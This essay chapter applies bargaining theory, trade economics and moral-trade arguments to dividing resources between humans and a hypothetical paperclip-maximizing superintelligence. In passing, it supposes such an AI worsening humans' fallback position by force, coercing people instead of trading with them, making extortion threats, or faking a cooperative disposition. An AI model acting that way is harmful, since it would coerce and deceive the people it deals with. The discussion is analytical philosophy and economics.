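*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. It assumes that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Each person has a utility function that represents their choices among gambles as well as sure things. If Smith is indifferent between a Buick for certain and an even chance of a Cadillac or nothing, then the Buick's utility is halfway between that of the Cadillac and that of nothing. Such choices do not fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale, much as one can measure the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

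The two people also have a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. Writing u₁ and u₂ for their utilities under an agreement and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities without one, Nash looked for a rule that meets three conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The parties never settle on an agreement if another would give both of them more.
- **Symmetry.** If the possible agreements look the same from both sides, both sides gain equally.
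- **Independence.** If the parties would choose a certain agreement from a large set of options, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

Nash also took for granted that changing the units of either utility function leaves the agreement unchanged, which textbooks usually list as a fourth condition. He proved that only one rule satisfies them all: choose the agreement that makes the product

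(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible.

To prove this, we can set both disagreement utilities to zero and choose the units so that the agreement with the largest product of utilities gives each side exactly 1. No agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) that gave it a small enough probability would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the options therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one edge along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). By independence, the parties also choose (1, 1) from the smaller set they actually have.

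In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Jack kept the toy, the gains would be more nearly equal, at 8 and 6, but the product would be 48. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by 100 changes the products to 6,000 and 4,800, so the first trade still comes out higher. Nash remarks that the utilities in his table are "to be regarded as arbitrary", and Bill's 6 for the knife could reflect a love of carving or a plan to stab someone.

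Because the choice of units doesn't affect which agreement the formula selects, the formula can't reflect a claim that one side's goals matter more. Suppose a human negotiator argues that saving lives is a thousand times more important than making paperclips, and multiplies the human utilities by a thousand. The product rises a thousandfold for every possible agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product. The claim can't be entered any other way, because the formula's only inputs are the utilities each side could reach and the disagreement point.

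Kibris explains that people can use the rule to describe how real negotiations turn out or to decide what an arbitrator should recommend. It poorly describes a negotiation between people and a superintelligence, because Nash assumes equal bargaining skill and a superintelligence would probably have more. An arbitrator could still recommend the same split, but would need a reason to think it fair.

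### One unit of resources

Let the humans and the maximizer divide one unit of resources, such as land or energy. The humans get x and the maximizer gets 1 − x. Suppose first that each side's utility equals its share, so that twice as much is twice as good. Call the disagreement utilities dH for the humans and dP for the maximizer. Nash's rule maximises

(x − dH)(1 − x − dP),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

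x = (1 + dH − dP)/2.

Each side keeps what it could have had alone (its disagreement point), and they split the rest equally. If the disagreement points are equal, the humans get half. If the maximizer could secure 0.9 alone and the humans nothing, only 0.1 remains to share, and the humans get 0.05.

The second result follows from the same rule as the first, applied to a different starting point. An arbitrator who gives the humans a twentieth of the world has not been bribed or intimidated, and can show that both sides gained equally from the agreement. The formula also gives both sides a motive to change the starting point before they bargain. The maximizer adds 0.05 to its share by raising its own fallback by 0.1, and gains just as much by lowering the humans' fallback by 0.1, for example by wrecking their farms. If the gain from either step exceeds the resources it uses, even an agent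 that means to keep every fair bargain has reason to take that step.

The split also depends on how much each side values additional resources. Perhaps the first resources feed and house people, and later ones add less. Suppose human utility is √x, where x is the humans' share, so that a quarter of the resources gives half the satisfaction of having everything, while the maximizer values every extra paperclip equally. If neither side gets anything without an agreement, Nash's rule maximises √x(1 − x), and the humans' share falls from a half to a third. They would accept a guaranteed quarter of the resources as readily as an even chance of everything, which makes them cautious about holding out for more. This result conflicts with the view that fairness should favour whoever has the more urgent needs.

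Human values affect the outcome only through their curvature. Suppose the paperclip maximizer now has the square-root utility, so each extra paperclip matters less to it, while the humans want as many happy descendants as possible and count each one equally. The humans now get two thirds. They would get the same share if they wanted as many statues of a dictator as possible and counted each one equally.

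### Rival rules

Economists have not agreed on a single rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique solution. On their rule, each side receives the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Writing m₁ and m₂ for the best each party could do without pushing the other below its disagreement point, the rule selects the efficient agreement at which

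(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

When utility equals share, this gives the same split as Nash's rule. In the square-root case it requires √x = 1 − x, so the humans get about 0.38 instead of a third.

The two rules differ because two principles conflict. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* calls them independence and monotonicity. Independence is Nash's condition that removing options nobody was going to choose should not change the outcome. Monotonicity, in this sense, requires that a party should not lose when its possibilities improve at every level of the other party's satisfaction and the other party's own range stays the same. Each sounds reasonable, but no rule that meets the standard conditions can satisfy both.

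In one case against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each side's utility equals its share and neither side gets anything without a deal, so both this rule and Nash's give the humans half. A treaty then forbids the humans to take more than half. Nash's rule still gives them half, which is all they were going to get anyway. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives them a third, because the most they could have gained has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

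Nash's rule can also give an awkward result. Suppose the humans and the maximizer can choose any of three agreements, or a lottery among them, with utilities (humans first) of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Both rules select the third. A new technique then replaces that agreement with (1, 0.7). For any given human utility, the maximizer could now have at least as much as before, and usually more. But Nash's rule selects (1, 0.7), so the maximizer's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both sides' utility to about 0.77.

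| Preferences and fallbacks | Human share, Nash | Human share, Kalai and Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Utility equals share; no fallbacks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Utility equals share; maximizer can secure 0.9 alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Human utility √x; no fallbacks | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Human utility √x; maximizer can secure 0.9 alone | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Maximizer's utility is the square root of its share; no fallbacks | 0.67 | 0.62 |

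Another rule scales each side's utility to run from 0 to 1 and picks the division with the largest sum. In the square-root case, that gives the humans a quarter. Rachmilevitch cites a proof by Cao from 1982 that Nash's solution always lies between this one and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Here Nash's solution gives the humans a third, which is between a quarter and 0.38. Changing the rule affects the human share much less than changing the disagreement point does. Even so, the differences could prevent an agreement between two sides that are both committed to fairness. If the humans believe in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and claim 0.38, and the maximizer believes in Nash's and claims two thirds, their claims add up to more than there is.

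Some rules do compare one party's utility with another's. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, studied "egalitarian" solutions, which compensate cooperating players equally on a common scale of utility. Applying such a rule here requires deciding how many paperclips equal a life. Suppose a judge decides that a given amount of resources does three times as much for humans as for the maximizer. Equalising the benefits then gives the humans only a quarter of the resources, because they need less to gain the same amount, while maximising the total benefit gives them everything. Both divisions depend on the judge's opinion about worth, which comes from outside the rules and lowers the humans' share under one while raising it under the other.

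de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, points out that Nash's theory is written in utilities, whereas economics normally starts from goods. He restated Nash's conditions for settings with actual goods and lotteries, and recovered Nash's unique solution after adding a condition that preferences about unavailable alternatives should not matter. So even when the theory is written in terms of goods, the ranking of those goods still comes from the parties' preferences.

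### Gauthier's moral bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that morality has the same source as Bill and Jack's trade. He wanted to show that even someone who cares only about satisfying their own preferences has reason to accept moral limits, and that these limits are the ones rational people would agree to in a fair bargain.

The first part of his argument concerns keeping agreements. A straightforward maximiser defects whenever it would gain by doing so, so other people avoid dealing with it if they can tell. A constrained maximiser, in Gauthier's term, cooperates with others who are disposed to do the same, provided the joint result is close enough to the fair bargain, and otherwise pursues its own interests. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, two constrained maximisers who recognised each other would both leave the extra share alone, while two straightforward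 maximisers would both take it. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and then to act as one. His argument requires agents to be fairly good at detecting one another's dispositions, since an agent that convincingly faked a cooperative disposition could benefit from others' trust and still cheat.

The second part determines the terms. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up:

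(m − u)/(m − d).

Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement in which the largest such concession is as small as possible. In the square-root case, if the humans receive a share of a third, they concede 42 per cent of their possible gain and the maximizer concedes 33 per cent. If they receive 0.38, both concede 38 per cent. With two parties, the principle therefore gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Contractarianism*, Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain in 2013 and described rational agents as cooperators who refuse to leave joint benefits unclaimed. His new principle maximises the smallest proportionate gain. This changes the account of rationality but apparently not the split, because the fraction of a gain that a party receives and the fraction it concedes add up to one.

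Gauthier takes the parties' preferences as given. For him, acting rationally means satisfying one's own preferences as far as possible, and the bargain does not determine which preferences a person should have. He makes one exception, for preferences about the other parties. His bargainers do not care how the others fare, and he regards envy and spite as irrational because they hinder mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dimock's worry that if the bargainers did care about each other, people could exploit that concern, particularly in women raised to put others first.

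A small calculation supports this worry. Two partners divide one unit and get nothing if they fail to agree. One cares only about her own share. The other also values each unit her partner receives at a quarter of a unit of her own. Nash's rule gives the caring partner a third. If she values her partner's units at half her own, she gets nothing. Minimax relative concession gives her 0.43 in the first case and a third in the second, still less than the half she would get if she cared only about her own share. Love is one of the human goods at issue, and here it lowers the share of the person who feels it. Excluding such preferences, as Gauthier does, protects her share only by ignoring her love.

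Gauthier saw that a bargain struck from an unjust starting point would also be unjust. John Rawls called such an outcome "to each according to his threat advantage". To prevent it, Gauthier added a proviso, adapted from Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by leaving others worse off. If the maximizer took its 0.9 from the humans by force, the proviso cancels that advantage and the human share rises back from 0.05 to 0.5. If it would have collected the same 0.9 had humans never existed, it has not violated the proviso and may keep the 0.9.

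The proviso can benefit the weaker party far more than any choice among bargaining rules, so it matters whether self-interested agents have reason to accept it. Gauthier thought that coerced agreements would be unstable because the losing side would not keep them willingly. That is plausible when the parties are roughly equal, but an agent strong enough to enforce bad terms has much less need for the other side's willing compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about symmetry. Thrasher objects that assuming symmetrically placed bargainers is a substantive constraint that a theory built on self-interest is not entitled to, while Thoma defends the assumption. If Thrasher is correct, even the fairness of the procedure needs support from something besides rationality, and the argument from convergence is in doubt at its third step, well before it reaches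 human goods.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi approached fairness from the position of someone ranking outcomes for a whole society. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), he derived a rule for combining individual preferences from assumptions that seem very weak. Each individual ranks lotteries consistently, in the technical sense that the individual maximises expected utility. The social ranking does the same. And if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking is indifferent too. It follows that the social ranking must take the form

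W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

apart from an added constant. Social utility is a weighted sum of whatever the individuals' utility functions measure. If the ranking must also favour anything that is better for someone and worse for no one, every weight can be positive.

A social ranking that isn't based on adding up people's utilities risks going against everyone's preferences. Suppose each side's utility equals its share, and compare a wasteful agreement that gives each side 0.4 with a coin toss that gives everything to the winner. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 for each side, so both prefer it, but a social ranking that favoured equal results would put the sure 0.4 first. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay, applies this point to an AI that must combine everyone's preferences into one utility function. It argues that any method other than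 adding up individual utility functions can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone, and recommends agreeing on a way to normalise those functions before adding them.

The division then depends almost entirely on the weights. With human utility √x and the maximizer's utility equal to its share, equal weights give the humans a quarter of the resources. Doubling the human weight gives them everything, and halving it instead leaves them a sixteenth. The theorem is compatible with all three. Harsanyi held that the amount of factual information available about individuals determines whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements. Normalising the utility functions produces definite weights, but only by assumption. For example, counting each side's favourite outcome as 1 assumes that a universe full of paperclips ranks level with the best future humans can imagine.

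Philosophers have long questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Amartya Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility to sum into social welfare, so his result "asserts a good deal less than classical utilitarianism does". They try to answer the complaint by introducing an observer who already judges society in the classical utilitarian way, and extending that observer's judgements to lotteries. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls a closely related point "the standard objection", that the theorem adds up utility numbers whose connection to well-being must be established separately.

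The connection would make a great difference to the maximizer. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an introductory essay, takes a person's utility to mean how good the state of the world is for that person. If nothing can be good or bad for Yudkowsky's maximizer, because it has no feelings, its term drops out of the sum and the humans get all the resources. Here the substitution test gives a different answer, since replacing a feeling creature with an unfeeling one changes the result even if both have the same preferences, but that difference comes from a view about what makes a life go well. Someone who already holds that view can use Harsanyi's theorem to combine lives, but the theorem does not require it, so a maximizer can accept all of his assumptions, read utility as preference, and still value paperclips.

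### Ultimatum games in fifteen societies

People divided things fairly long before anyone wrote down a product of utilities. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) compared how people divide money in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which an experimenter provides a sum of money, one player proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for at least a local day's wage.

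If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any positive amount and the first would offer the minimum. But university students usually offer half, with an average of 40 to 45 per cent, and reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. In the fifteen societies, the average offer ranged from 26 to 58 per cent, a much wider spread than earlier studies of students had found.

| Society | Average offer | Rejected | Sharing in daily life |
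|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation outside the family |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Large gifts put the receiver in debt |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their catch for others to share out |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | 4 of 20 invented offers | Whaling crews cut up the catch into fixed shares |

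Several groups played the game in ways that resembled their everyday lives. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau rejected offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. Henrich and colleagues link this to a local custom of seeking status by giving gifts. Under this custom, anyone who accepts a large gift owes the giver a favour whenever the giver asks for it. In Ecuador, the experimenter paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua about a quarter, although the two peoples live together and often intermarry.

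Two features of economic life accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between societies: how much people gained from working with others outside the family, and how far they took part in markets and larger settlements. Age, sex, wealth and schooling explained very little. These figures need some caution because some samples were small (ten pairs each among the Kazakhs and the Torguud Mongols) and the researchers ranked the societies by lining up and comparing the groups they had studied. They also could not tell whether markets make people more generous with strangers or generous people take more readily to markets.

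These results give some support to convergence, since no society behaved purely selfishly and none had an average offer near zero. People everywhere apparently have some idea of a decent share, but that share ranges from a quarter to more than half, and the Au can consider a share too large. From the offers, an outsider could make a fair guess at how a people makes its living, which is more than the strong thesis allowed, but would learn very little about what they sing, whom they love, or what they would do with the money.

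### When people value fairness itself

So far this section has treated fairness as a way of dividing things that people want for other reasons. But many people also want fairness for its own sake, and in that case a cooperative norm has given them something to value. Henrich and colleagues argue that people absorb the rules of their own society as they grow up, until norms such as treating strangers equitably become "valued goals in themselves".

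Their experiments give the claim some support. A player who rejects an offer in a single anonymous game gives up money and gains no reputation. Generous offers are weaker evidence, because a proposer may fear rejection. Three of the societies therefore also played a version in which the second player could not refuse. On average, the Orma of Kenya still gave away 31 per cent, the Tsimane of Bolivia 32 per cent and the Hadza 20 per cent. Habit may explain part of this. When the Orma played a different game, in which players contributed to a common fund, they recognised it as their own custom of collecting for a school or a road, and wealthier players gave more, as the custom requires. Even so, it is hard to deny that many people care about fair shares beyond what they gain from being fair.

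Fairness can therefore be a final value, but it is an unusual one because it depends on other values. Two agents that cared only about equal shares would be as content with nothing each as with a vast amount each. They would also have no objection to destroying the whole supply, which is roughly what happens when a player rejects a low offer. The shares have to consist of something the parties want, and a preference for fairness does not determine what that is.

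A taste for equal division could still do a great deal for human goods indirectly. Suppose the maximizer came to value equal division with humans for its own sake, strongly enough to forgo the 0.9 it could secure alone. It would give humans half of the resources instead of a twentieth and turn the other half into paperclips. With ten times as much to live on, people would have far more room for art, play and friendship. No bargaining rule in this section offers them as much from such a weak position. But they would gain this only if the maximizer had this particular taste and applied it to humans. Henrich and colleagues trace the taste in people to a capacity for cultural learning that evolved in human groups, and their explanation gives no reason to expect it in an agent with a different history.

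## Trade: how agents with different aims both gain

An agent that doesn't care about fairness may still want to trade with people, because trade can leave it with more of whatever it wants. This can be true even if the agent is better than people at making everything.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 units of compute (processing time on computers) or 50 units of food, while a human can make 1 unit of compute or 2 of food. Both want some of each. The AI might give food to people in return for repairing its data centres. The AI can make more of both than the human can, but it gives up 2 units of compute for each unit of food it makes, while the human gives up only half a unit.

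Suppose the human and the AI can trade food for compute one for one over an eight-hour day. Without trade, the human spends half the day making food and half making compute, and the AI spends just under ten minutes making 8 units of food. With trade, the human makes only food, the AI makes only compute, and the human gives the AI 8 units of food for 8 units of compute.

| | Without trade | With trade |
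|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 food, 4 compute | 8 food, 8 compute |
| AI | 8 food, 784 compute | 8 food, 792 compute |

Both would gain at any price between 0.5 and 2 units of compute per unit of food. Choosing a price within that range is a bargaining problem of the kind Nash studied. Economists call the principle behind these gains comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's classic example, a quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and a quantity of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Both countries gain when England trades cloth for Portugal's wine, even though Portugal needs fewer men to make either.

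In the table, trade doubles the human's compute but raises the AI's by only about one per cent. The AI's daily gain is worth less than five minutes of its time, so it would not bother to trade if negotiating and checking the food took longer. An online essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, reports that some people see comparative advantage as a reason to trust powerful AIs. The essay's own example is even more lopsided. The human makes a cat video and trades it for two hamburgers, which saves the human 10,000 joules of effort and the AI 10. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also points out that a superintelligence that can coerce people has no need to trade with them.

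### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem is a general result about trade among many agents. Levin (2006), in the lecture notes *General Equilibrium*, proves it for an economy without production. Each agent has a utility function and starts with a bundle of goods, its endowment. Levin calls these utilities and endowments the "primitives" of the economy. Given a list of prices, each agent chooses the bundle it likes best among those it could afford by selling its endowment. If total demand for every good then equals total supply, the prices and bundles form a Walrasian equilibrium. Under the theorem, if every agent always prefers more goods to fewer, this equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no reallocation of the goods could make one agent better off without making another worse off.

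To prove this, suppose that the same goods could be shared out differently, with a bundle yᵢ for each agent, so that one agent was better off and none was worse off. The agent that prefers its new bundle could not have afforded it, or it would have bought it. The others' new bundles must cost at least as much as their endowments are worth, since otherwise they could have afforded something slightly larger and better. Adding up over all agents gives

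p·Σyᵢ > p·Σeᵢ.

The new bundles together cost more than all the existing goods, so they must contain more of some good than exists, which contradicts the supposition.

Preferences enter the proof only through the assumption that an agent buys a better bundle if it can afford one. The proof is the same whether the bundle is better for painting or for making paperclips. Endowments matter just as much to the result, and Levin points out that it can be Pareto optimal for one person to have everything. If humans bring a millionth of the world's resources to market, they will do at least as well as they could without trading, but they will still be poor. Even preferences and endowments together don't always determine the outcome. One of Levin's examples, with two consumers and two goods, has three equilibria, in which the first good costs half as much as the second, the same, or twice as much.

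Levin also warns that the model makes "heroic" assumptions, including that no agent expects its own purchases to move prices. A superintelligence that ran half the economy would know that its purchases moved prices, so the theorem would not apply to it.

An outsider can learn fairly little about agents' values from prices. Under standard assumptions, if everyone consumes some of every good, then for any two goods, all agents end up willing to exchange small amounts at the same rate. If food and compute trade one for one, a little more food is worth the same amount of compute to a poet as to a paperclip maximizer. Their purchases reveal more, but an agent that buys steel could be planning to make bridges, sculptures or paperclips.

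### Which wants leave room for trade

The theorem holds whether the gains from trade are enormous or nil. The size of the gains does depend on what the parties value, because it depends on how their wants fit together. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse examine this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people with different moral views could reach a very good future by making deals with one another.

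Suppose there are 100 nearby star systems and 100 distant ones, and the humans and the maximizer each own 50 of each. The maximizer can make one batch of paperclips in any system. The table shows a possible deal for each of four things the humans might want. The humans' score is their number of useful star systems, and the maximizer's score is its number of batches of paperclips.

| What the humans want | Deal | Humans' score | Maximizer's score |
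|---|---|---|---|
| As many systems as possible, anywhere | None | 100 | 100 |
| As many nearby systems as possible | 50 distant systems for 40 nearby ones | 50, rising to 90 | 100, rising to 110 |
| 60 nearby systems and no more | 30 distant systems for 10 nearby ones | 50, rising to 60 | 100, rising to 120 |
| Systems anywhere, which both sides can use at once with a 10 per cent loss | Share all 200 | 100, rising to 180 | 100, rising to 180 |

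When the humans and the maximizer both want as many systems as possible and don't care which, every system one gains is a loss to the other, so they have nothing to trade. If the humans care about location, they can exchange distant systems, which are worthless to them, for nearby ones. If sixty nearby systems are enough for the humans, they can get everything they want and still leave the maximizer with a larger gain. Sharing systems helps most, but only if one side's use of a system doesn't spoil it for the other.

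In Forethought's example, two groups want different things, and one can be satisfied with limited resources. Most people might be content with a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation that filled the Milky Way, while a minority wanted as much happiness as possible across the universe. If the minority took all the other galaxies, both groups would get nearly the best future they could imagine. A group's share of the wealth may matter less than how much others want the same things. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can buy most of them, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

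To illustrate sharing, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that a group that values only bliss and another that mainly values wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. But they are doubtful about such "hybrid goods" when each side wants as much of its own good as its resources can produce. The most efficient arrangements of matter for bliss and for wisdom are probably each very specific, so a compromise might be inefficient at producing either.

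Agents with similar values can gain less from trade than agents with different values. In another of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship matters most, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods at once. By the same reasoning, humans might gain more by trading with a machine that wanted cold, empty space for its computers than with one that wanted Earth-like planets for a slightly different idea of the good life.

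Knowing what two agents want therefore helps to predict what they will trade. Inferring what they want from what they trade is much harder, because agents with identical tastes also trade if one owns all the flour and the other all the water. Comparative advantage alone can explain why the AI and the human exchange food for compute, even if they have the same values. An outsider who saw the humans swap distant star systems for nearby ones could rule out that both sides valued every system equally, but couldn't tell whether the humans wanted the nearby ones for concert halls or for prison camps.

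### Moral trade

In Levin's model, each agent's utility depends only on its own bundle of goods. Many people also care about what others do, and the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *Moral Trade* (2015) how they can bargain over that too. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, thinks that animals don't matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Without either changing the other's mind, they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give one per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul's change of diet raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her own effect on animal suffering.

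Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Even opponents can trade this way. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so both would prefer to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Both can still gain if each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause, while the trade would give Oxfam $2,000. They should therefore make the trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

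Ord describes the general case by scoring every option twice, once for how choiceworthy it is on each party's moral view. One option, the default or disagreement point, is what happens if they don't trade. The parties can agree on any option that both rank above the default. Sometimes no such option exists. Two people might each prefer working alone on their own project to joining the other's, even though either project would achieve far more with both of them on it. They can then toss a coin to choose a project, or one can join the other's project in return for a donation to a cause the joiner supports.

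Each agent needs some evidence of what the other has done, unless they can trade without any contact. Victoria must trust that Paul is not eating meat in secret. She must also trust that he would not have given it up anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and considers it harder to secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help with Victoria's first worry, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done without it. Moral trade also creates a perverse incentive, since someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

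These difficulties may partly explain why moral trade is rare. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to match donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans and send the matched money to charity. It closed before any trade took place, apparently because of doubts about election law.

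If Paul wanted statues of himself as much as he wants to relieve poverty, he could offer to give up meat in return for donations to a statue fund, and Victoria would have just as much reason to accept. Ord acknowledges that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the traders' own views, and that it can make things worse by the views of people outside the deal. He thinks serious harm is unlikely. If there is an objectively correct morality, he argues, people's moral views probably cluster near it, so making the world better by those views will usually make it better in fact. That is a reasonable hope for trade among people, but it depends on what the traders already value, and nobody has offered a similar reason to think that a paperclip maximizer's aims are close to correct.

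### Compromise and the best futures

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how far such trades could go after superintelligence arrives. They assume, and argue elsewhere, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They think most people are unlikely to agree on which futures those are and work towards them. They find it more promising that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to hold the correct moral view and uses its resources to bargain with everyone else.

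Their conclusions depend on which view of value is correct. On some views, there is a limit to how good the future can be. If so, and if bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones, compromise would probably bring the future close to that limit, because the minority could get what it needs by giving up fairly little in trade. On other views, value keeps growing in proportion to the resources devoted to it, so a tenth of the resources yields only about a tenth of the possible value. Trade would then add little if the other powerful parties also wanted as many resources as possible for their own purposes.

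In that case the outcome depends heavily on how much the minority owned before trading. Forethought's essay gives a rough estimate: if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those whose wants grow in proportion to resources. Even if all of them held the correct view and owned an average share, they would control about one per cent of that group's resources. Great wealth could make the competition stiffer, because people who have satisfied their ordinary wants may turn to unlimited ones, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

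Threats can make bargaining worse than having no dealings at all. Suppose Bob cares about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. The threat works only because Bob cares about animals. If he complies, he loses resources he would have used for good, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would probably rather Alice had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, and could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

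In an example from a footnote in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, agents spend one per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If a unit of bad cancels a unit of good, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one for the lost good and one for the harm. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good that the other 99 per cent could do. Preventing threats would therefore be very valuable on many moral views. But the essay questions whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, and whether such a system would last.

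Compromise can also fail without threats. If only a few people hold power, the correct view may not be represented. A majority could ban something that it cares little about but that a minority values highly, as many countries have banned psychedelic drugs. If people divided resources today by Nash's rule, many might be satisfied with the goods that improve an ordinary life. But once they are immensely rich, they may just want more of everything, which is much harder to satisfy. Even so, the arguments for trade and convergence made MacAskill more hopeful. He now estimates the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at five to ten per cent of what it might be, up from less than one per cent in an earlier book.

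None of these trades serves the correct view unless somebody holds it. One objection is that people have often produced good results without aiming at them. Humanity became vastly richer although hardly anyone was trying to enrich it, and Adam Smith remarked that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest. Forethought's essay accepts this history but doubts that everything valuable works like wealth. Someone always owns wealth and wants it, whereas the beauty of a wild landscape might be valuable without benefiting anyone. People who looked after their own interests could also create digital servants with miserable lives, or fail to create additional people whose lives would have been good.

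The same reasoning applies to human goods. A future rich in love, music and play might need only a tiny fraction of the available galaxies. If humans could still bargain, they would have a good chance of buying that fraction from agents that wanted the rest. This is probably the best support that trade can give to the argument from convergence. But it is human demand that gives the machines a reason to leave room for music, and if that demand disappeared, they could keep trading with one another without any music.

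### Merging into one agent

Two agents could go beyond trade and replace themselves with a single successor that pursues a mixture of their aims. Suppose that one wants paperclips and has 99 per cent of the bargaining power, and the other wants staples and has 1 per cent. They might build a successor that maximises

W = 0.99P + 0.01S,

where P is the number of paperclips and S the number of staples, and give it everything they own. Neither would then need to guard against the other. If they had been wasting a tenth of their metal on mutual defence, a merger that preserved their shares would give each about 11 per cent more to use.

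But this formula would not preserve their shares. If a piece of metal can become either one paperclip or one staple, W is highest when the successor makes only paperclips. It makes staples only from material that yields more than 99 of them for each paperclip given up. Without such material, the staple agent would do better to keep its hundredth of the metal. If the successor instead maximised 0.99 log P + 0.01 log S, it would use exactly 1 per cent of the metal for staples. The agents could also hold a lottery that gave the staple agent a 1 per cent chance of deciding how to use all the metal. All three arrangements fit the description "99 per cent paperclips and 1 per cent staples", so the agents would have to agree on more than the weights.

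Separate agents trading at market prices can end up with the same goods that a merged agent would have given them. Levin shows that, when utility functions are smooth and have diminishing returns, every Pareto optimal allocation, including that of any Walrasian equilibrium, maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. A merged agent maximising that sum would choose the same allocation. An agent's weight is larger when an extra unit of money would add less to its utility, so its weight usually grows as it gets richer.

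If humans joined the merger with a weight of one in a million, and each party's share of the resources matched its weight, humans would receive a millionth of the resources. In the Milky Way alone, that would be at least a hundred thousand stars, enough room for concerts and friendships. But if none of the merging agents wanted music, it would have no weight in the successor's utility function, and the successor would make music only if that helped it produce paperclips or staples.

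## Universal rules and the goods every agent needs

Bargainers and traders start from whatever they happen to want. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought morality could not start there, so in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he looked for a principle that binds every rational being regardless of its wishes. If he found one, it would also bind a superintelligence, however strong its bargaining position.

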